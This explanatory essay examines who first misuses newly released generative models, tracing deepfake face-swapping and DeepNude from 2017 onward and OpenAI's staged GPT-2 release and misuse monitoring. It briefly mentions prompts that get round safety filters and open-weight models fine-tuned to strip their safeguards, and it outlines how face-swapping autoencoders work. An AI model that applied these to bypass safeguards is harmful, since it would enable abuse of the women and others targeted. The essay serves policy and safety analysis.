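# Who first misuses newly released generative models

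## What counts as first, and how anyone would know

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or video and produce new material of the same kind. Since capable ones began to reach the public in the late 2010s, people have misused them to make fake pornography, defraud strangers, fill websites with spam and fabricate statements by politicians. Developers and outside experts usually try to predict who will misuse a model before it is released, and their guess affects whether developers release it, in what form and with which safeguards.

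Predictions about who will misuse a model do not always match what is observed. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible misusers into three tiers. They thought the most likely to have the means and motive were advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced groups with long-term agendas, usually working for a state. Their monitoring instead found people with little understanding of machine learning discussing misuse on public forums. When the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in August 2022, users of the message board 4chan made fake pornography of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*.

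Any claim about who first misused a model depends on how "first" is defined and on whether anyone could observe the misuse. 4chan users post what they make and government hacking units don't, so seeing misuse on 4chan first is not enough to conclude that experts fear the wrong people.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a generative model in a way that causes or risks harm to others. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and also excludes accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. But it counts attacks on the models themselves, such as prompts that get round a safety filter. Under the definition used here, such an attack counts only if someone then uses the result in a way that could hurt another person, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw and reports it has not misused the model. Talking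 about a model does not count either, so the forum users who discussed GPT-2 in 2019 were not its first misusers.

A case can count as misuse whether or not the user broke the provider's rules. In Argentina, one presidential candidate's staff released altered images of him, including some that showed him as a soldier in battle. Marchal and colleagues include such cases, which often violate no terms of service, because voters who don't know how a campaign made its images can be deceived.

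### How a model gets out, and who can watch it

A trained model consists largely of its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models published in full, including their training data. Tracing misuse depends on who can observe the model's users.

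A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can log requests, limit them and ban accounts. Outsiders see only the outputs that become public and whatever the provider chooses to publish. Even the provider can be wrong about who is sending the requests. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes extortionists who stole a victim's AI access key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

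Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it, and the developer can't observe how they use it. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose in the thousands. Outsiders can count these models because hobbyists share them publicly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared ten open-weight video models and found that people used at least four of them disproportionately for explicit content. Only one of the ten developers replied to a request for comment, and the reply was brief. A patient outsider may therefore know as much as the developer about what a community does with a model, though neither will know much about someone who downloads it and doesn't discuss or share what they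 do with it.

In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or restricted versions of a model first and larger ones later, after watching for misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. Anyone measuring how quickly misuse followed the release therefore has four possible starting dates.

A leak undoes a staged release. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, offered hosted access first and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted phase. The first users of a leaked model are likely to be people who frequent the place where the files appear, so how a model is released can help determine who uses it first.

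### Five kinds of misuser

| Type | Usual motive | Resources | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | Curiosity, amusement, sexual interest, a grudge | Spare time, a home computer or a cheap account | None |
| Online community | Standing among members, shared tastes or ideology | Many hands, pooled tools and advice, little money | A forum or chat group with no payroll |
| Commercial operator | Income from customers or advertisers | Servers, marketing, paid staff | A business, sometimes under a false name |
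| Criminal group | Income from victims, through fraud, theft or extortion | Stolen data, ways to move money, sometimes a large workforce | A gang or network with divided labour |
| State actor | Espionage, propaganda, control of critics | Public money, staff, time | An agency, or a contractor under its direction |

Security analysts more often rank attackers by ability. The American research institute RAND, for instance, uses five tiers, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list omits motive, which is reasonable for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because ability is the limiting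 factor there. The list is less useful for predicting who will make the first fake nude, because making one takes so little skill that motive matters more than ability.

The types overlap. A hobbyist who gives away a face-swapping program and later charges for a better version has become a commercial operator, perhaps within a month. Businesses and state operations are even harder to separate. Rybar, a Russian media network with some 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, published the sort of material that covert Russian influence operations have published for years. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a user tied to Rybar also had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious of these projects had an estimated budget of up to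 $600,000 a year. Criminals can also look like a community. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, each seemed to have their own tools and routines, yet Anthropic judged them parts of one operation. A lone hacktivist with a political cause is in the hobbyist row only because no other row fits.

The workable rule is to classify people by what they were doing, and for whom, when they misused the model, and to name both types where that remains unclear. The quality of the work no longer reliably indicates which type of person did it. In cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found a hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator all sustaining campaigns that would have needed teams of specialists a year earlier. An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse similarly found that technical skill no longer distinguished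 the dangerous users from the rest.

### Three meanings of "first"

"First misuse" can mean the first documented misuse, the first at scale or the first to cause serious harm. A misuse is documented if a dated public record of it exists. It is at scale if it involves more output or more targets than a person could manage by hand. It causes serious harm if it gravely damages someone's finances, safety or dignity. There is no agreed threshold for scale or serious harm.

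Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning model on day 0.

- Day 2: a hobbyist posts a clip of a film star reading an insulting script.
- Day 9: a security service starts phoning exiles in their relatives' voices, and lures one of them home to prison. Nobody outside the service knows how.
- Day 40: an advertising firm begins to clone celebrities without permission and places ten thousand fake endorsements in a month.
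- Day 200: a gang phones an accounts clerk in her director's voice and gets away with two million euros.

On the public record at the end of that year, the hobbyist has the first documented use, the advertising firm the first use at scale and the gang the first serious harm. Any of the three could correctly be called the first to misuse the model, depending on what "first" means. If a court file exposes the security service three years later, the date of the first serious harm moves from day 200 to day 9, and the party responsible is a state rather than a gang. The hobbyist still has the first documented use, a week before the security service.

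With sexual images, however, the first documented use and the first serious harm may well be the same event, because a fake nude of a real woman can do her serious harm as soon as it circulates.

### Who leaves a trace

Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that less skilled actors were easier to observe because they coordinate on public forums, while advanced persistent threats (APTs) were "notoriously difficult to monitor". They added that finding no misuse did not rule out misuse by states. Each kind of record similarly makes some actors easier to observe than others.

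Reporters write about what they can find and what readers will care about. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a bias in news coverage towards events that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story or involve measurable harm. Trolls, fake celebrities and spectacular frauds therefore get more coverage. Marchal and colleagues, who drew their cases from media reports, acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms are probably under-reported. Media reports also miss victims who don't want anyone to know what happened to them.

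Most of this also applies to incident databases, because they draw on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it; then a database must pick up the report and judge it in scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. The cases that get through tend to involve English-speaking, well-resourced victims, and governments may suppress terrorism cases for reasons of national security. The AI Incident Database also depends heavily on a small group of contributors. Volunteers submit cases and editors check them, and 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

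Which community appears to have misused Stable Diffusion first depends on which database a reader consults. The AI Incident Database's entry names 4chan and relies on a single press article. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a rival monitor that collects and classifies news automatically. The AI-written summary in its entry, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation*, mentions groups on Reddit but not 4chan.

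Providers' threat reports lean the other way, towards states and organised crime. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so a teenager who pesters a classmate with a chatbot's help will not appear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of accounts a provider bans partly reflects how much it spends on detection, so that number is not a reliable measure of misuse either. Providers also see only what happens on their own systems. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI used this and other reports to piece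 together an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, running partly on Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI might have seen very little of it if the user had not asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

Forum archives are the best source on hobbyists and communities, because posts are dated and people boast about what they do. But people also boast about things they never do, as the GPT-2 discussions showed. Much of the evidence can disappear when a site bans a group, and outsiders can't search private chats.

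Court files name people and give detailed dates, and they occasionally reveal a state's involvement. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad through fake social media accounts, among other means. But prosecutors must identify people before charging them, which can take years, and a complaint is only an allegation until a court has tested it.

### Four facts for each release

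Comparing releases requires four facts about each: when the model became available, who developers or experts feared would misuse it, who the first documented misuser was, and how long after the model became available that misuse occurred.

The date of availability is the first day when people outside the developer's chosen group could use the model by any route, including a leak. When hosted access, a leak and an official release fall on different days, the choice of date can change the answer. Some 4chan users had Stable Diffusion before its official release, so the time from official release to first misuse could be negative.

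Evidence of whom people feared has to come from what they wrote before or at the release, because people adjust their views afterwards. These statements often lack detail. Zhang examined how the safety policies of twelve leading developers describe potential attackers in weapons and cyber misuse. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several described no attacker.

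A claim about who first misused a model is only as reliable as the record supporting it, and that record must tie the misuse to that particular model. A faked clip cannot be counted as a model's first misuse if no one knows which model produced it.

The lag is the time from a model's release to the misuse itself, not to the news story about it. A group's first documented misuse can come later than its actual first misuse but never earlier, so the documented lag is an upper limit on the true one. For trolls the two are probably close, since trolls publish within hours or days. For a state, the documented lag may be years too long. If the first documented misuse is on day 2 for a hobbyist and day 700 for a state, the hobbyist needed at most two days, but the state may still have come first.

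## Face-swapping: a Reddit hobbyist and his followers, 2017 to 2020

One person seems to have made the first generative tool to cause a public scandal. In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" wrote a program that replaced the face in a video with someone else's, and used it to put famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. He opened a forum of the same name on 2 November, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). People now call almost any realistic synthetic recording of a real person a deepfake.

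*AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) brought the hobbyist to wider attention on 11 December. By then he had posted videos with the faces of four actresses and a singer. He told Cole, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, that he was a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher. When she asked whether he had thought about consent and blackmail, he said that any technology can be used with bad motives, and that he saw no harm in more ordinary people taking up machine learning.

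The hobbyist had an audience before he had a face-swapping program. Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) reports that fans had been making fake nude pictures of celebrities with image editors for years, and that Motherboard first came across him in a forum for pornography with celebrity lookalikes. He was both the developer and the first documented misuser, so there was no release decision to weigh and no real lag to measure between release and misuse.

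### How the program swaps a face

The program is an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. During training, the computer compares the rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts both parts to shrink the difference.

Face-swapping needs one encoder and two decoders. Call the performer in the existing video A and the celebrity B. The encoder handles pictures of both women, but decoder A only ever rebuilds A and decoder B only ever rebuilds B. Because the one encoder has to supply both decoders, its numbers come to describe whatever varies in the same way in both faces, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the lighting. The fixed features of each face end up in that woman's decoder. With E for the encoder, D for the decoders, and *a* and *b* for pictures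 of the two women, training aims at

D_A(E(*a*)) ≈ *a* and D_B(E(*b*)) ≈ *b*.

To swap the faces, the program then computes D_B(E(*a*)) by encoding a frame that shows A and giving the numbers to decoder B. That decoder can only draw B, so it draws B with A's pose and expression. The program pastes the result over A's face and repeats this for every frame.

The user "deepfakes" gave Cole a rougher account of the same idea. He could generate millions of distorted pictures of a celebrity from a few hundred originals, and the network learned to turn each one back into her face. When he fed it another person's face, the network treated that as one more distorted picture and "corrected" it.

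Everything he needed was free or cheap. The program ran on Keras and TensorFlow, which are free machine-learning libraries, and he collected faces from Google's image search, stock photographs and YouTube. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher whom Cole consulted, estimated that a decent consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours and an ordinary processor in days. This takes little computing because the network has to learn only two faces, whereas an image generator such as Stable Diffusion has to learn to draw nearly anything. The videos had visible flaws. In one, a box sometimes appeared around the actress's face, and her mouth did not quite match the words.

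No one who supplied the hobbyist's tools could have stopped him. He used TensorFlow, which Google gives away as a general tool, and he compared his algorithm to one that researchers at the chip maker Nvidia had used to turn a summer scene into a winter one. Neither company had a user account to close. Only the websites that showed the videos were in a position to interfere.

### FakeApp and the ban

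At first, forum members needed some programming knowledge to make their own videos. In January 2018 another Reddit user, unconnected to the first, released FakeApp, a desktop program that anyone could install and supply with pictures. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron describe how a New York Times reporter tried it with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. He got a semi-realistic video, then a better one with help from someone experienced.

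The Next Web (2018) reported that the forum had 15,000 members on 25 January. According to Vice's *Reddit Shuts Down Deepfakes*, it was approaching 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on 7 February, a nearly sixfold rise in two weeks. FakeApp and heavy press coverage arrived in the same month, so it is hard to say which drew the new subscribers. Many of them may only have watched the videos without making any.

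Reddit cited its rule against involuntary pornography. Twitter, Pornhub, Discord and the image host Gfycat had all banned such videos in the preceding week. One Reddit user quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) thought the site had acted because of the publicity, not its own morals. The dates somewhat support this view, since the forum had been open for more than three months and notorious for eight weeks before Reddit acted. By then, members were already setting up elsewhere.

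### What experts feared in 2018

Two of the best-known warnings about synthetic media appeared in the same month as the ban. One of them, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), describes what 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and several policy groups expected over the next five years. They began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, well before the Reddit forum existed, but finished writing after the videos had become news.

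*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described political uses of fake video, such as realistic footage of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, alongside personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts. It described these concerns as most significant in authoritarian states, and noted that national intelligence agencies already used automated social media accounts to influence opinion. It also predicted that AI in general would enlarge the set of people able to carry out an attack, as FakeApp did.

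Brundage and colleagues mention sexual deepfakes at the end of their chapter on political security. They treat the videos as an early sign that people may stop trusting what they see, and the crackdown by websites as evidence that platforms can slow the spread of a technique. The passage does not discuss the women in the videos.

Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deepfakes*, wrote much more about the women. Their essay, published on 21 February, begins with fake sex videos and how they shame victims and damage their careers, and predicts that stalkers will use them to torment victims. But they also call this use "just the tip of the iceberg", and most of their concrete scenarios concern politicians taking bribes, soldiers murdering civilians, or a false missile alert. They name hostile foreign intelligence agencies first when discussing who will cause these harms, but expect the tools to spread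 quickly to many others.

*Deep Fakes*, the longer paper, predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be female and gave evidence that celebrities would not be the only targets. One Reddit user had asked how to make a pornographic video of his ex-girlfriend. Another man on the chat service Discord said he had made a "pretty good" one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her social media accounts.

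Sexual abuse did feature in the early warnings, but mostly as a prelude to something worse. This can reasonably be defended, since forecasters write about what has not happened yet and the pornography had already happened. Still, Vice complained later that year that the media reaction had focused on possible political hoaxes when the people harmed so far were women.

Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher and one of the 26 authors, backed the political forecast with a bet. In June 2018 she wagered a cocktail that, before the end of the year, a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world and pass two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018). That December, Hwang observed in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (2018) that the technology had not appeared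 in the American midterm elections, and he was betting against a significant appearance in 2020 too.

### The 2019 census

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold software for detecting synthetic media, tried to count what people were making. Ajder and colleagues collected the data in June and July 2019. They used Google and forum links to find websites dedicated to deepfake pornography, then used a program to list every video on the largest ones. They also searched for the word "deepfake" on the ten most popular general pornography sites. On YouTube that search mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they counted the videos from channels that specialised in making deepfakes.

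They found 14,678 videos, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. The dedicated sites held 13,254 of them and the general pornography sites held 802. Videos on the four largest dedicated sites for which they had view counts had been watched about 134 million times. Every person they identified in the pornography on the top five sites was a woman, and a quarter were South Korean, mostly singers. On the YouTube channels, 61% of the subjects were men.

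A search of this kind finds videos that their makers openly label as deepfakes. Someone who wants viewers to believe a forged speech will not put "deepfake" in the title, so the method was bound to miss the forgeries that Brundage and colleagues had feared. It also missed private chats, still pictures and much of the web outside English. Ajder and colleagues identified the women in the videos by matching names against Wikidata, a public database of well-known people, which would not include a private victim such as an ex-girlfriend. Their finding that 99% of the women worked in entertainment is therefore weak evidence of how many private women had become targets.

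The 96% figure is best read as describing the open trade, which was overwhelmingly sexual. It cannot rule out covert political use. But a forgery capable of disrupting an election would have attracted reporters and forensic analysts however it was labeled, and by the summer of 2019 Ajder and colleagues had no confirmed example.

They did present two political crises as landmark cases. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd, and opponents declared the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers who cited the video attempted a coup. In Malaysia, a sex tape allegedly showing a cabinet minister with a rival's aide surfaced in June 2019, and the minister's supporters called it a deepfake. Analysts found no sign of manipulation in either video, and on that evidence neither case counts as misuse of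 a generative model. Both fit what Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend, in which the existence of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording.

The fake political video that reached millions in 2019 was made without AI. In May, someone slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. The video had 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours.

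The closest case to the feared state actor was a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", who supposedly worked at a leading American think tank. In March and April 2019 the account connected with people on the staffs of government officials, and it had 52 connections when LinkedIn removed it. Experts believed it was part of a foreign spying operation, and its portrait had flaws typical of a computer-generated face. If the experts were right, a state was using generated faces within about 17 months of the Reddit forum's opening. The portrait was a single still image of a woman who did not exist, made with a different technique from face-swapping. Ajder and colleagues also list a fake Bloomberg journalist who approached investors betting against Tesla, and an insurer's account of a company defrauded with a cloned voice.

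### From hobby to product

People soon began making money from face-swapping. Someone registered the earliest of the dedicated pornography sites in February 2018, the month of the ban, and by 2019 all of these sites carried advertising. Ajder and colleagues found websites that made videos to order for as little as $2.99, and individuals who charged $30 for a face swap.

DeepNude went further by removing the need for a source video. The app, which launched on 23 June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. The free version covered the result with a large watermark, which a $50 licence reduced to a small mark reading "fake".

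Cole wrote about the app for Motherboard on 27 June. The attention brought so many visitors that the servers failed within a day. The developers then withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude". Three weeks later they put it up for sale at $30,000 and found an anonymous buyer. In the listing, they reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June. As sellers, they had a motive to inflate these figures, but the crash suggests that demand was real.

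By then copies were circulating beyond the developers' control, and two new websites offered what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month's unlimited use. Again there was almost no lag between release and misuse, because DeepNude had no other purpose. A threat model concerned with who might abuse a developer's tool does not fit this case, since the developers themselves were selling the abuse.

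In October 2020 Deeptrace, which had renamed itself Sensity, described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that apparently ran on a copy of DeepNude. Users sent it a photograph and received a fake nude, and they could pay to remove the watermark. Sensity found that users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July. Users said most of their targets were private individuals, the group that was hardest to detect in the 2019 census and that commercial undressing apps have mainly exploited since 2023.

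### MrDeepFakes and its closure

The Reddit community continued elsewhere after the ban. Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and groups for deepfake makers in 2019. The 13 that disclosed their size had 95,791 members in total, though some people were probably counted more than once. The most important new site was MrDeepFakes, which opened a week after the ban and combined a video library with a forum where makers helped one another. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed its users to MrDeepFakes for technical support.

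MrDeepFakes was also a market where members paid others to make videos. Its 48,734 posts with images or video over about seven years came from 1,880 contributors, a small number for a site with such a reputation.

The site closed on 5 May 2025, citing the permanent withdrawal of a critical service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including synthetic ones, without consent. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined what happened next on 4chan and two large unnamed sites. They compared each section devoted to synthetic sexual images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing weights so that the mix matched the section's trend before the House vote. They estimated the effect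 from any gap that opened between the two afterwards.

Activity rose on all three sites. Posts in the first site's deepfake section rose by about 737 a week relative to its comparison, and the section gained 111 newly active contributors. On the second site, posts labeled "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, while those labeled "fakes" and "celebrities" showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests gained nearly 3,300 posts a week. To check whether these results could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it were the affected one. The 4chan board moved further from its comparison than any other, but the test included only ten boards, so chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

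It is less certain whether the makers moved from MrDeepFakes. The vote and the closure came a week apart, and the method cannot separate their effects. On the first site, the rise began in March, before either event and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan had been offline for most of the second half of April. Better or cheaper image tools would also have increased activity in the AI sections without affecting ordinary pornography, which would look the same as migration from the outside. The study is much stronger evidence that the closure did not reduce the total.

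The targets had changed as well. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86% as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people. Most of the women targeted seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a different 4chan board and six Reddit forums from June to November 2025 in *It Takes a Forum*. Their data begin after the closure, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison, but they do show how members divided the work. On 4chan, skilled members shared models and taught newcomers, and the researchers linked these teachers to 56% of the cases in which a user began making images. Reddit had more advertising. Seven years after Reddit banned the first deepfake forum, the six forums linked to 54 commercial undressing apps.

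## GPT-2 and GPT-3: feared propagandists, actual spammers, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared what other people would do with the full one. Over the next nine months, its staff wrote down which people they were worried about, looked for them and reported what they found, so their prediction can be compared with the outcome.

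### Why OpenAI held the model back

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) from everything before it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability it gives to a passage of *n* words is the product of the single predictions:

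P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 has no fixed purpose because it will continue almost any opening, whether from a news story or a racist rant. Fine-tuning narrows the kind of text it produces. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. Although the list includes spam, the discussion that follows is mostly about politics. It warns that the technology makes disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that malicious actors, some of them political, already use automated accounts and teams of trolls to drive people out of online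 debate.

GPT-2 was an awkward tool for propaganda or spam because someone had to read its output and discard the bad passages. It usually took a few tries to get a good passage. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that the training pages covered heavily, such as Brexit, but the results could be poor on technical subjects.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

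### Three tiers of malicious actor

In August 2019, Solaiman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set out a threat model with three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling websites with spam. The top tier was advanced persistent threats (APTs), which they considered most likely to have both means and motive. Money, politics or a desire to cause chaos could motivate people in any tier.

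This ranking makes sense if misusing a language model takes skill and money. Misusing GPT-2 took some skill in February 2019, because users had to run the code themselves. By May a programmer named Adam King had put the released versions on a website where anyone could type a sentence and read the continuation. Skill was then no longer much of a barrier, as had happened with face-swapping after FakeApp came out a year earlier.

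### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. (Its early announcements give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its May update, OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest model but substantially less risky than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. This is an argument from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. OpenAI also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the model needed, and what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe.

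Outside partners tested the unreleased versions of GPT-2. In August, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the articles from the model's attempts, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The Cornell group later had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a scale that went up to 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. The score rose much less between the last two sizes than between the first two, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model.

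A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got usable synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could misuse the model, but was not evidence that any group had done so.

Meanwhile others were rebuilding GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, helped make an open version. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text.

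If a recent graduate could rebuild GPT-2, so could a well-funded state agency. Withholding the weights could therefore delay only people in the two lower tiers, whom OpenAI feared less. OpenAI came close to conceding this in November, when it wrote that motivated actors can replicate language models without any release.

A better argument for the staged release was the precedent it could set, which did not depend on stopping states. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model called Grover, applauded the intent but questioned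 "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI's staff watched forums and chat groups where people discussed disinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They saw a good deal of talk about misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but it had faded by the May release. Interest rose and fell with press coverage. Solaiman and colleagues found few explicit plans for misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

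When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said the search had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which depend on sending huge numbers of messages because very few succeed. OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing this, and no cases of anyone doing it.

Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments experimenting with GPT-2 and other language models, but they named neither the governments nor the purposes. The experiments were not necessarily misuse, since a government might just as easily have wanted to detect propaganda as to write it. Still, they were a sign of practical interest from the kind of institution OpenAI feared most, and the evidence for them had not come from watching amateurs on public forums.

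How much a fruitless search can prove depends on the chance that it would have found something. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a certain type of actor was misusing the model. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the probability of misuse is 50% for both amateurs and states. If forum monitoring had an 80% chance of catching amateur misuse, finding none would lower the probability of amateur misuse to about 17%. If it had a 5% chance of catching state misuse, finding none would lower the probability of state misuse only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the detection rates follows from what Solaiman and colleagues wrote about how hard APTs are to monitor. "No strong evidence of misuse" was therefore fair evidence that spammers and trolls had not taken up GPT-2 in 2019,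 but almost no evidence about whether states had.

No one could search the internet for GPT-2's text directly either. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but said this was too inaccurate to use alone. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that classified 95% of both human and machine posts correctly would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore come from people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

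### The 2020 reassessment

OpenAI published its next assessment in 2020, in the paper that introduced GPT-3, a model of the same type with 175 billion parameters. Its researchers had kept watching the forums and reported fewer instances of experimentation since the spring of 2019 and "no successful deployments". That wording does not rule out a few failed attempts, which the earlier statements did not mention. The researchers concluded that low- and mid-skilled actors posed no immediate threat, though a significant gain in reliability could change that.

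Professional threat analysts, when asked about advanced persistent threats (APTs), reported no discernible change since GPT-2's release in the operations that stood to gain from language models. This is stronger evidence than an absence of discussion on forums, because it concerns what states were doing rather than what they were saying. The analysts could still have missed an agency that quietly used the model to write what its staff would have written anyway.

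The analysts' reason was that nobody had convincingly shown language models to be much better than existing ways of producing text, and that methods for controlling what the models wrote about were at an early stage. A state with a propaganda office already employs people who can write. GPT-2 would have saved it some wages, but staff would have had to run a new system and check unreliable drafts.

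That reasoning undercuts the 2019 ranking. An APT with the resources to misuse a language model can also manage without one. A spammer with no writers, or a bored teenager, gains far more from free generated text relative to what he had before. Solaiman and colleagues had asked who was able and motivated to misuse GPT-2, while the analysts' answer depended on how much the model would add.

Reliability was the other obstacle. OpenAI's researchers imagined a disinformation bot that produces nonsense 1% of the time. A person would still have to check everything it posts, which would limit how far the operation could grow. The researchers expected developers to solve this problem eventually, and malicious actors to become more interested once that happened.

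They were right about that, since both criminals and state operators appear regularly in the records from 2023 onwards. In 2024 Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it to a financial trade, where an investor can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to time it correctly. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

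### What OpenAI saw once it ran the model itself

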